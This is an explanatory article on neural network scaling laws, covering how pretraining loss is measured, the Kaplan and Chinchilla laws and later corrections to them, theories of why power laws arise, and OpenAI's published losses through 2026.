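# Neural network scaling and whether it will persist inside larger technical systems

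## The claim and the terms it uses

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It passes numbers through layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of each connection. These strengths are the network's parameters, and large networks have hundreds of billions of them. Researchers have found that networks improve along smooth curves as they get more parameters, training data and computing power, or compute. Scaling means deliberately increasing all three. Many forecasts of AI assume that the curves will continue and that neural networks will remain central to the field. In use, though, a network is one part of a larger technical system that includes control software, tools, tests, monitoring and people, and a fault in any of these can spoil the result.

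### From a network to a working system

Most of the evidence concerns language models, networks that read and write text in tokens (words or parts of words). Nearly all the leading ones use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" layers calculate how much each earlier token matters for what comes next.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes an enormous body of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, a probability of 1 in 100 gives 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives zero. An optimisation program then adjusts the parameters to reduce the penalty slightly, and the cycle repeats. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International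 AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The average penalty on text the model has not seen is the pretraining loss, which is what researchers mean by a language model's prediction error.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but makes a poor assistant. Post-training adjusts the parameters further, using worked examples, human judgments of which answer is better, and above all reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well, such as code that runs or a correct sum. Inference is the use of the finished model. The parameters stay fixed while the model produces a token, adds it to its input and repeats the process. The amount of compute used for inference can vary, because the model can write out long reasoning before it answers. Bengio and colleagues observe that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training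 and from compute used during inference, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger pretraining runs. The word "scaling" has therefore come to cover these later stages too, and two people who disagree about whether scaling has slowed may be talking about different stages.

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no clear, consistent definition of either term. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, and that a system consists of a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. By these definitions, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT, which joins several models to a chat window and web access, is a system. The distinction can matter in court. Sun and colleagues recount a case in which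 a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a Chinese chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because system-level components had led the model to produce the material.

A coding agent divides the work between a model and a harness, the software that runs the model as an agent. For example, a developer reports that an online shop charges sales tax twice on discounted goods. The harness puts this report in the model's input with general instructions and a list of tools. The model produces tokens requesting a file, which it cannot open itself, so the harness opens the file and adds its contents to the input. The model then writes a change, and the harness applies it and runs the shop's tests. Two tests fail, so the harness adds the error messages to the input and the model tries again. Once the tests pass, the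 loop stops and a colleague reads the change before it goes live. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (Gu, 2026) similarly describes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a model with tools for navigating a codebase, editing files and running commands.

Suppose that in 100 such jobs the model makes 20 bad changes and the tests catch 15 of them, so five reach the reviewer. A new model makes only 10 bad changes. If the tests still catch three-quarters of them, two or three reach the reviewer. But the tests might have caught all ten of the errors that the new model avoids. In that case, five bad changes still reach the reviewer, who may be reading less carefully after hearing how good the new model is.

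### Five premises

The claim that scaling will persist inside larger technical systems consists of five claims, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

1. Prediction error falls smoothly with scale. This is a statement about the record so far, and measurement can settle it.
2. The fall will continue. This is an extrapolation, and it needs inputs as well as a curve. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a projection in which training uses up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, and also recalls that in 2022 deep learning had supposedly reached diminishing returns already.
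3. The fall brings abilities that people can foresee. Nobody pays for a smaller average logarithm. They pay for repaired software, and something has to connect the two.
4. The same family of networks stays the core component. At present that family is the transformer.
5. The reliability of what people deploy depends on the surrounding parts as well as on the model. Reliability here means how consistently a system succeeds across repeated runs, changed conditions and long tasks. Capability is a weaker notion: what a system can do at least some of the time, under good conditions.

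Premises 1 to 3 form a chain that can break at any link. Error may stop falling for lack of data after years of predictable decline, or it may keep falling while the things people care about stop improving. The failure of premise 4 could be good for AI progress, since a better design would replace the transformer and speed up everything else. Premise 5 is compatible with all the others, so even a firm believer in scaling can accept it. People disagree about how much it matters. The surrounding system may matter less each year if better models need less checking, or more if people give those models longer and riskier work.

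### Where the two halves come from

The case for scale is older than the transformer. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) drew on 70 years of AI research to argue that general methods which exploit computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. The program that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Computer Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. The essay is a short argument from prominent examples and does not count cases that went the other way. Sutton also claims less about particular technologies than some of the essay's admirers do. He backs search and learning, and learning played little part in the 1997 chess victory. The essay therefore gives some support to the idea that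 progress through computation will continue, but none to the idea that it will come through the transformer.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes numerical forecasts based on this general faith. Shortly after the training run began, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of the company's own code, using a curve fitted to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. Before training finished, it also registered predictions for a set of programming problems, leaving out the 15 hardest and sorting the rest into six groups by difficulty. These predictions held up well, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The results are impressive, but outsiders can only partly check them because OpenAI withheld the model's size and training compute.

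The other half of the claim comes from people who had to keep machine-learning products running. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues warned from their experience at Google that such products are quick to build but expensive to maintain. By their estimate, a mature system might end up as at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue code" that moves data in and out. They summed up the underlying difficulty as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In a system that combines several models, improving one can make the whole less accurate if its remaining errors coincide more often with the errors of the others, a worse result than in the coding example above, where the better model merely failed to help. Sculley and colleagues also held that tests before release cannot show that a system is working in a changing world, and that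 live monitoring with an automated response is critical for long-term reliability. Their examples include advertising and spam filtering, where a model has one narrow job, so applying the lesson to general-purpose agents requires new evidence.

Matei Zaharia and colleagues gave "compound AI systems" their current name in a 2024 post for Berkeley's AI research laboratory, according to the survey *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025). The post described a trend towards combining components to get better results than a language model gives alone. Another survey, *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), uses the post's definition of a compound AI system as one that tackles AI tasks with multiple interacting components. Each component added to the model makes up for some weakness in it. In the scheme of *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed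 and Compound AI Systems* (2026), a retriever fetches outside information because the model's knowledge stops at training, a tool executor hands exact calculation to ordinary code, and a guardrail makes safety a property of the whole system. Engineers can update any of these components without retraining the model, though some, such as retrieval, add time to each request.

Gu goes further than premise 5 and argues that progress in agents will depend "as much on system design as on stronger foundation models". Gu cites cases in which a redesigned harness raised scores with the same model. However, Gu describes the framework built on these cases as conceptual, so it does not measure whether system design matters as much as stronger models.

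Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that the loss of large models is highly predictable but their specific abilities and outputs are not. Performance on a single task can change abruptly while overall performance changes smoothly, because each task is a tiny part of what a model does. The paper compares this to weather, where the seasonal average is easier to forecast than a given day. It concludes that predictable improvement attracts investment and speeds up deployment, even though unpredictable abilities and outputs make the consequences of deployment hard to anticipate.

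### Smooth, predictable, persistent, central

People arguing about scaling often conflate four properties, though any one of them can hold without any of the others. Improvement is smooth if performance rises steadily, without jumps or reversals. It is predictable if somebody could have stated the next value before seeing it, and persistent if it continues. This kind of network is central if it is still at the core of the larger system.

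A trend that looks orderly in hindsight may still have been hard to forecast. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of coding agents, measures capability by time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that an AI completes half the time. A trend fitted only to leading models from before the coding-agent era was too low for all eight leading models that followed, with a median ratio of observed to predicted horizon of 3.6. Part of the gap may come from changes in the mix of tasks or in the choice of models. Even so, the result qualifies the statement in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that capability has improved predictably for six years, since on this measure the direction of change was predictable but the amount was not.

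Performance can also be predictable without being smooth. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 each question many times and took a majority vote. On high-school physics questions, accuracy first rose with the number of calls and then fell. Voting amplifies the model's most likely answer. With two possible answers, a question that the model gets right 60% of the time comes out right 64.8% of the time after three votes, while one that it gets right 40% of the time drops to 35.2%. In a mixed set, total accuracy can rise as results on the easy questions improve, then fall once those have little room to improve and results on the hard ones keep getting worse. The curve reverses, so it is not smooth in the sense used here, but Chen and colleagues could predict its course, and the best number of calls, from a small number of samples.

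Smoothness doesn't guarantee persistence either. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected benchmark scores for thousands of models and estimated, for each level of pretraining compute, the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. An S-shaped curve, which is smooth but eventually flattens, described this boundary well. On some tasks, the models soon reached a ceiling that did not change afterward.

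In the same data, persistent progress was not always predictable. On four of the six benchmarks, a boundary fitted to one period's models held for the next period's, and the share of models below it stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard mathematics problems, the forecast from compute failed because newer models kept exceeding the old boundary.

A design can stay central even when its abilities don't improve smoothly. GPT-3 kept the same basic design at every size, but Ganguli and colleagues report that its accuracy on three-digit addition was below 1% for every version under 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real or come from the way answers are scored. We also can't infer much from predictability about what will stay at the core. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from smaller models trained by the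 same method, so the forecast was conditional on that method. It would have been just as accurate if someone had made the network obsolete a week later by finding a far better design.

Speech recognition is a historical case of progress continuing after its core technology was replaced. In a 1970s competition sponsored by the American defence research agency DARPA, as Sutton tells it, statistical methods based on hidden Markov models beat rivals that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Decades later, deep learning produced much better recognisers by using more computation, larger training sets and even less human knowledge. The trend towards computation continued even though the method changed, so a forecaster in the 1980s would have done better to bet on the trend than on hidden Markov models.

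## Scaling laws: how prediction error falls with size, data and compute

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experimental results, that gives a model's prediction error from its size, training data or training compute. The premise that error falls smoothly rests on these formulas. Two of them, from 2020 and 2022, guided later large training runs but implied conflicting choices about how to train a model.

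### What the loss measures

A language model gives a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each token in turn. Take the sentence "The kettle is boiling.", which is five tokens with the full stop, and suppose a model gives them 0.05, 0.001, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.5, each time in light of the words before. The product is 0.00000125, or 1 in 800,000. Such products shrink to almost nothing within a paragraph, but the logarithmic penalties used in pretraining turn the product into a sum. The five penalties here are 3.00, 6.91, 1.39, 1.61 and 0.69. They add up to 13.6, and their average, the loss, is 2.72. For a text of T tokens:

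L = −(1/T) × [ln p(token 1) + ln p(token 2, given token 1) + … + ln p(token T, given all earlier tokens)]

The loss is measured in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here about 15, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

Half of the total penalty comes from "kettle", and most of that will remain after any amount of training, because almost any noun could follow "The". Suppose that two continuations are equally common in some context. The best possible forecast gives each a probability of 0.5, and its penalty is 0.69 every time. A model that gives one of them 0.9 and the other 0.1 has a penalty of 0.11 half the time and 2.30 the other half, an average of 1.20. The loss therefore has a floor, the entropy of the text, which depends on how unpredictable the writing is. Nobody can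 measure the floor for natural language directly, so researchers estimate it by extrapolating from real models.

Losses are comparable only between models that split text into tokens the same way and are tested on the same text. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so they raise the loss per token without making the model worse.

### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

A power law has the form L = a/x^α, where L is the loss, x is a quantity such as the number of parameters, and a and α are constants. Taking logarithms gives ln L = ln a − α ln x, a straight line with slope −α. Each doubling of x multiplies the loss by 2^−α, whatever the starting point. If α is 0.076, a doubling cuts the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

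Under a pure power law, the loss would eventually approach zero, but it cannot fall below the entropy of text. Adding this floor, E, gives L = E + a/x^α, where x is model size, data or compute. On log-log axes, the gap L − E follows a straight line, while the loss itself flattens as it approaches E. This flattening is hard to see when the loss is far above E, so a power law without E can still fit the data well.

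### Two laws, two recommendations

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss fell as a power of the number of parameters (exponent 0.076), the amount of data (0.095) and the compute used (0.050), provided the other two factors did not limit the model. The network's shape had little effect, and changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few per cent. Similar measurements go back at least to 1993, according to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), but some of the trends in the 2020 paper spanned more than seven orders of magnitude.

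Training compute is roughly C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction, and working out the corrections to the parameters takes about twice as many operations. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who wants a bigger model must train it on less text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best N grew as C^0.73 and the best D as C^0.27, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text.

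*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this advice seems at odds with the exponents, since loss fell faster with data than with parameters. The explanation is that bigger models learn more from each token, so they reach a given loss after fewer tokens. By this reasoning, it is better to build a very large model and stop training it long before its loss levels off. Developers did roughly that. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, and all were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

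In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split of compute between parameters and data in three ways. First, they trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at every level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each, finding that loss was lowest at an intermediate size. Third, they fitted one formula to all the runs. The three methods estimated that the best number of parameters, N, grows as compute raised to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively. Parameters and data should therefore grow about equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each for ten times the compute.

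Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, with the same compute budget. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large text collection, and correctly answered 67.6% of the questions in a broad academic exam, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. They warn that Chinchilla's training set, which was four times as large as Gopher's, may contain more of the test text, and that they had only two comparable runs at this scale. Their smaller test partly avoids the first problem because it compares two models trained under nearly the same conditions. At 10^21 operations, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, close to their own recommendation, beat one with 4.7 billion, close to the earlier recommendation.

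### Why the first law gave the wrong advice

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every run, so a loss measured partway through was worse than a short run with its own schedule would have achieved. This turned out to explain only a small part of the difference, although it was plausible and nobody offered another explanation for two years.

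In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the mistake on purpose and then removed the suspected causes one at a time, using more than 900 training runs on two web-text datasets. The table gives the exponent for the best model size after each change, and the range of best token-to-parameter ratios across compute budgets.

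| Change to the experiment | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' method | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the final layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

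The final layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. Kaplan and colleagues also gave every model the same 3,000-step warm-up, an opening period in which the learning rate climbs from near zero, so a small model could reach the end of its ideal training run while still warming up. In most runs they used the same batch size, the amount of text processed before each adjustment, which allowed only a few hundred adjustments at the lowest compute budgets. These choices distorted the results for small models far more than for large ones, which changed the slope of the fitted line.

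Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, explained most of the discrepancy with algebra. They took Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, left out the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into numbers), restricted it to the model sizes used in 2020, and recovered an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. In five tiny models they trained, changing only how they counted parameters moved the exponent from 0.49 to 0.74. They attribute the discrepancy mainly to the counting, whereas Porian and colleagues find that the warm-up and the optimiser mattered too. The two findings differ partly because Porian and colleagues were reproducing the original raw exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had already corrected to 0.73 to allow for batch size. Both teams agree that learning-rate decay wasn't the main cause.

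Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings because models of different depths fell on different curves with them included and on a single line without them, but this cleaner fit was misleading. Goodness of fit would also have favoured the wrong law in Porian and colleagues' RefinedWeb experiments, where a straight line accounts for 99.9% of the variation in best model size under the faulty method and 99.7% under the corrected one. The errors nearly cancelled in the plot of loss against compute, where the faulty and corrected curves almost overlap. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the loss quite well from the faulty experiments and then trained a model several times too large.

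Extrapolation distinguished the two better than fit did. A power law with a floor predicted the loss of larger runs well in the fully tuned experiment and poorly in the others. Loss fell smoothly in both studies, so the dispute does not undermine the first premise, but the smoothness did not guarantee that anyone had drawn the right practical conclusions from the curve.

### The Chinchilla formula in numbers

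The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their runs is:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the estimated floor on the loss. The term in N is the extra loss a model of limited size would have even after perfect training, and the term in D is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, and 70 billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, so the size term is 406.4/4,870 = 0.083. It trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 is about 2,520, so the data term is 0.163. Adding the constant 1.69 gives a predicted loss of 1.94. With ten times the compute, split evenly between size and data, the model would have 221 billion parameters and train on 4.4 trillion tokens. The terms would shrink to 0.056 and 0.118, and the predicted loss would be 1.86.

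Ten times the compute lowers the total loss by less than 4%, but it lowers the reducible part, the amount above the floor, by 29%, from 0.247 to 0.175. The reduction adds up over a text, so 0.072 nats per token makes a 1,000-token article about 10^31 times as probable under the model. The next tenfold increase in compute would lower the loss by only 0.05 nats per token.

The constants themselves need care. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They obtained a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69, a size term of 482/N^0.348 and a data term of 2,085/D^0.366. Putting the same budgets into both versions gives these losses:

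| Budget | Hoffmann and colleagues' constants | Besiroglu and colleagues' constants |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Ten times the compute, split evenly | 1.865 | 1.921 |
| Ten times the compute, all on parameters | 1.891 | 1.929 |
| Ten times the compute, all on data | 1.859 | 1.931 |

The original constants imply that putting the whole increase into data works better than the even split the same paper recommends. Besiroglu and colleagues noticed this inconsistency in another form. The original fit implies about 70 tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla was trained on 20, and the paper's other two methods also gave about 20. They traced the inconsistency to two errors. The fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed, and the paper had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which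 is enough to inflate the data term by about 13%. The early stop had also produced error bars so narrow that justifying them would have taken some 600,000 training runs.

The correction restores support for the equal split but lowers the estimate of how much improvement remains. Chinchilla's prediction error is 0.25 above the floor with the old constants and 0.16 above it with the new ones. Any estimate of how close models are to perfect prediction therefore depends heavily on the floor, E, which nobody can observe.

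### What smooth scaling needs

Researchers get curves like these only when several things work at once. This helps explain why the field took so long to find them, even though making a network bigger is an obvious idea.

The training objective has to keep rewarding deeper knowledge of the data. Next-token prediction does this well. A model can lower its average penalty only by giving more probability to what people wrote, and there is always some rarer pattern left to learn. A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, by contrast, can get nearly all of them right while using little of each picture, and making it larger after that helps little.

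For prediction error to keep falling with scale, the data must contain patterns at every level of rarity, repeated often enough to be learnable. On random digits the loss stays at ln 10, or 2.30, however large the network, while a network would learn everything in a multiplication table almost immediately. Ordinary web text happens to lie between these extremes. A scaling law describes progress on the training text as a whole, which includes celebrity gossip as well as mathematics.

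The architecture must be able to represent these patterns and to pass numbers through many layers without letting them grow too large or shrink to almost nothing. Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but worse on later ones, where there was more context to use.

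The optimiser, the program that adjusts the parameters, must stay stable and keep making progress over a very long training run. A short test can miss differences between optimisers. Hoffmann and colleagues found that AdamW overtook its predecessor, Adam, only about 80% of the way through training, so a team that stopped the comparison halfway would have chosen Adam, the worse optimiser.

Scaling also depends on infrastructure, including enough chips, software that keeps them working together, and code without subtle bugs. Suppose a bug leaks some information about upcoming tokens into the model's input. A small model may be unable to exploit the leak, while a large one learns to rely on it and then fails in real use, where the future text isn't available. The engineers discover this after they have paid for the large run. A curve can therefore flatten because of a problem that exists only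 at the new size, and it is hard to tell such a problem from a fundamental limit by looking at the curve alone.

### Why a power law?

Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory for any of their scaling laws, and that without one it is hard to know when to trust the laws. There are now several theories, which differ on what sets the exponents.

The most common explanation starts from the data. Suppose a language contains a long list of patterns, and the k-th most common one appears with frequency proportional to 1/k^1.3. A model with room for n patterns learns the n most common and fails on the rest, whose combined frequency is proportional to 1/n^0.3. The avoidable error therefore falls as a power law, and the frequencies of patterns in the text determine its exponent. With this exponent, a model with room for ten times as many patterns has half the avoidable error.

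Language has statistics of this kind. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives the scaling law from Zipf's law in three steps. Zipf's law leads to a vocabulary that grows as a power of the text's length (Heaps' law), then to similar growth in the text's total unpredictability (Hilberg's hypothesis), and then, with limited data, parameters and compute, to the power law in the loss. Each step needs its own assumptions, and the derivation doesn't explain why language follows Zipf's law.

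Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) went further in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* and predicted the exponent that describes how fast error falls with more training data when data is the limiting factor. They measured how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the context gets longer. They then calculated the exponent from these two measurements, with no free parameters. It matched the exponent they observed when training GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models on two quite different collections of text. This is a much harder test than fitting a curve afterwards, though it covers only the data exponent.

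*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues instead that the exponents come from the network and are nearly the same for all ordinary text. On this account, the softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities, slows learning in a way that gives an exponent of one-third for training time. The network also stores more features than it has dimensions, and the resulting interference is inversely proportional to its width. Its layers do similar jobs and average out one another's errors, which gives an inverse dependence on depth. Together these imply that avoidable loss is inversely proportional to the cube root of parameters and of data, and to the sixth root of compute when it is divided well between the two. Ten times the compute should therefore leave 68% of the avoidable loss. In the worked example above, the figure is 71% with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants and 66%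 with the re-estimated ones.

The agreement is encouraging, but a few noisy exponents near one-third are weak evidence. The two camps disagree about what happens when the training text changes. If the exponents come from the data, better text could make the curve steeper. If they come from the softmax and the layers, better text can only lower the curve, and making it steeper would require a different kind of network. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on general web text and on computer code, and again found a nearly equal split between parameters and data. But an equal split shows only that the two exponents are about the same size, which is consistent with both theories.

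### How fits go wrong

Most forecasts depend on the fitted power law but don't require knowing its cause. The fit can be wrong even when the underlying trend is real.

Fitting a scaling law over a narrow range can mislead, because a short piece of almost any gentle curve looks straight. Pearce and Song show that the relation between compute and the best model size, excluding embeddings, is not a power law, though it resembles one over the sizes used in 2020. When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the first, middle and last thirds of their best runs, the slopes also differed. This curvature suggested that even their recommended models might be too large at very high compute budgets.

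Kaplan and colleagues estimate that loss varies randomly by about 0.02 nats between otherwise identical runs. At the larger budget in the worked example, lowering the loss by that much takes more than twice the compute, so noise matters more than the smooth plots suggest.

Even without much noise, several curves may fit the data about equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the usual fitting method to four sets of training runs from earlier studies. They then searched for other curves that fit at least as well and extended them to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of this spread comes from poor optimisation, since the usual method had missed the best available fit by between 2% and 180%. A better search would narrow the range, but not always by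 enough. On synthetic data, two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold. A forecast that gives one curve and no range therefore leaves out uncertainty that matters to a buyer of chips.

The choice of formula can also introduce errors. The Chinchilla formula adds a term for size to a term for data, which implies that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that this works well for balanced models but is off by several per cent when a model has far too much or too little data for its size. They raised the sum of the two terms to a fitted power, so that increasing both together helps more than the separate gains would suggest. For runs well beyond the fitted range in both size and data, this cut the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% on their own models, but only from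 2.5% to 2.3% on another team's. The unbalanced cases matter in practice because, as Porian and colleagues note, developers increasingly train mid-sized models far past the compute-optimal point to get a model that is cheaper to run. At the compute levels of leading models, the two formulas give best ratios of tokens to parameters that differ by a factor of 100.

A fitted scaling law also applies only to the training recipe behind it. The survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) warns against mixing results from different datasets, because neither the predictions nor the best ratio of data to parameters carries over. It adds that the fit can depend on where the fitting program starts its search. Changing the recipe can alter the slope of a curve as well as its height. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, a shorter warm-up and better optimiser settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at the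 smallest compute budgets but by very little at the largest. A team that tunes its small models poorly will therefore fit too steep a curve and overestimate how much better its large model will be.

Kaplan and colleagues recognized that their scaling law would eventually have to fail. Their recipe increased the data so slowly that the predicted loss would eventually fall below what that much text could support. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. (A petaflop-day is a million billion operations per second for a day.) Two years later, Chinchilla's training run used about 6,800 petaflop-days.

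## Whether prediction error keeps falling: the record since 2022 and the supply of inputs

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that bigger pretraining runs were no longer producing the expected gains. The Information, in *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows*, reported that a large new OpenAI model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and one of the best-known advocates of scaling, told Reuters that results from scaling pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and the industry turned to reasoning models, which get much of their ability from post-training.

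Outsiders could not tell whether prediction error was still falling in the largest models, because the published scaling laws came from models far smaller than the commercial ones and the leading companies kept their own losses secret. Benchmark scores could not settle the question either, since they also reflect what developers do after pretraining. Two years later, OpenAI and then Anthropic released their losses, which provide direct evidence.

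### OpenAI's record

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the log-perplexity (another name for the loss) of 13 base models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of training. Some of the values are:

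| Base model | Loss | Average probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | about 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | about 0.876 | 42% |
| Level reached in 2026 | about 0.76 | 47% |

The percentages are e to the power of minus the loss. They are geometric means, so one very bad guess lowers them more than it would lower an ordinary average. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, and Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor. An ideal compressor could store a million tokens of this code in about 164 kilobytes at a loss of 0.91, and in about 137 kilobytes at a loss of 0.76.

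The loss fell unevenly. It dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it then hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Then in 2026 the loss fell below 0.8.

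So the reports of 2024 described OpenAI's situation fairly well but were a poor guide to what came next. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) takes the new figures as support for his claim throughout 2025 that pretraining had not plateaued. That is generous to his 2025 view, because at the time the main line of OpenAI's models had been flat for two years and only GPT-4.5 was clearly below it.

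GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's one clear attempt in those years to build a much larger model. Its loss fell, but probably by less than the scaling laws would have suggested. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote at its release that each half-step in OpenAI's version numbers meant roughly ten times the pretraining compute. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, ten times the compute removes about 29% of the avoidable loss. Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss on OpenAI's code, but this floor cannot be above 0.76, since a later model reached that level. If the floor is 0.5, GPT-4 had 0.41 of avoidable loss and the larger model should have reached 0.79. Even if the floor is 0.75, it should have reached 0.864, slightly better than the actual 0.876. This calculation uses an exponent fitted to different text and ignores a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens, but it agrees with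 what the reporters heard, that the big run had helped less than its builders had hoped.

### Why the fall sped up in 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data points, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article from the Swedish news site Techkoll, gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

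How much the decline has sped up depends heavily on the starting point. The slow early trend averages an initial drop with a long flat stretch. By Mowshowitz's account, GPT-5.5, a model from 2026, scored about the same as GPT-4.5, so part of the recent fall only regained a level that OpenAI had already reached with a bigger model. A straight line from GPT-4.5 to the 0.76 of late 2026 falls by about 0.07 a year, which is still three times the old rate but well below seven times.

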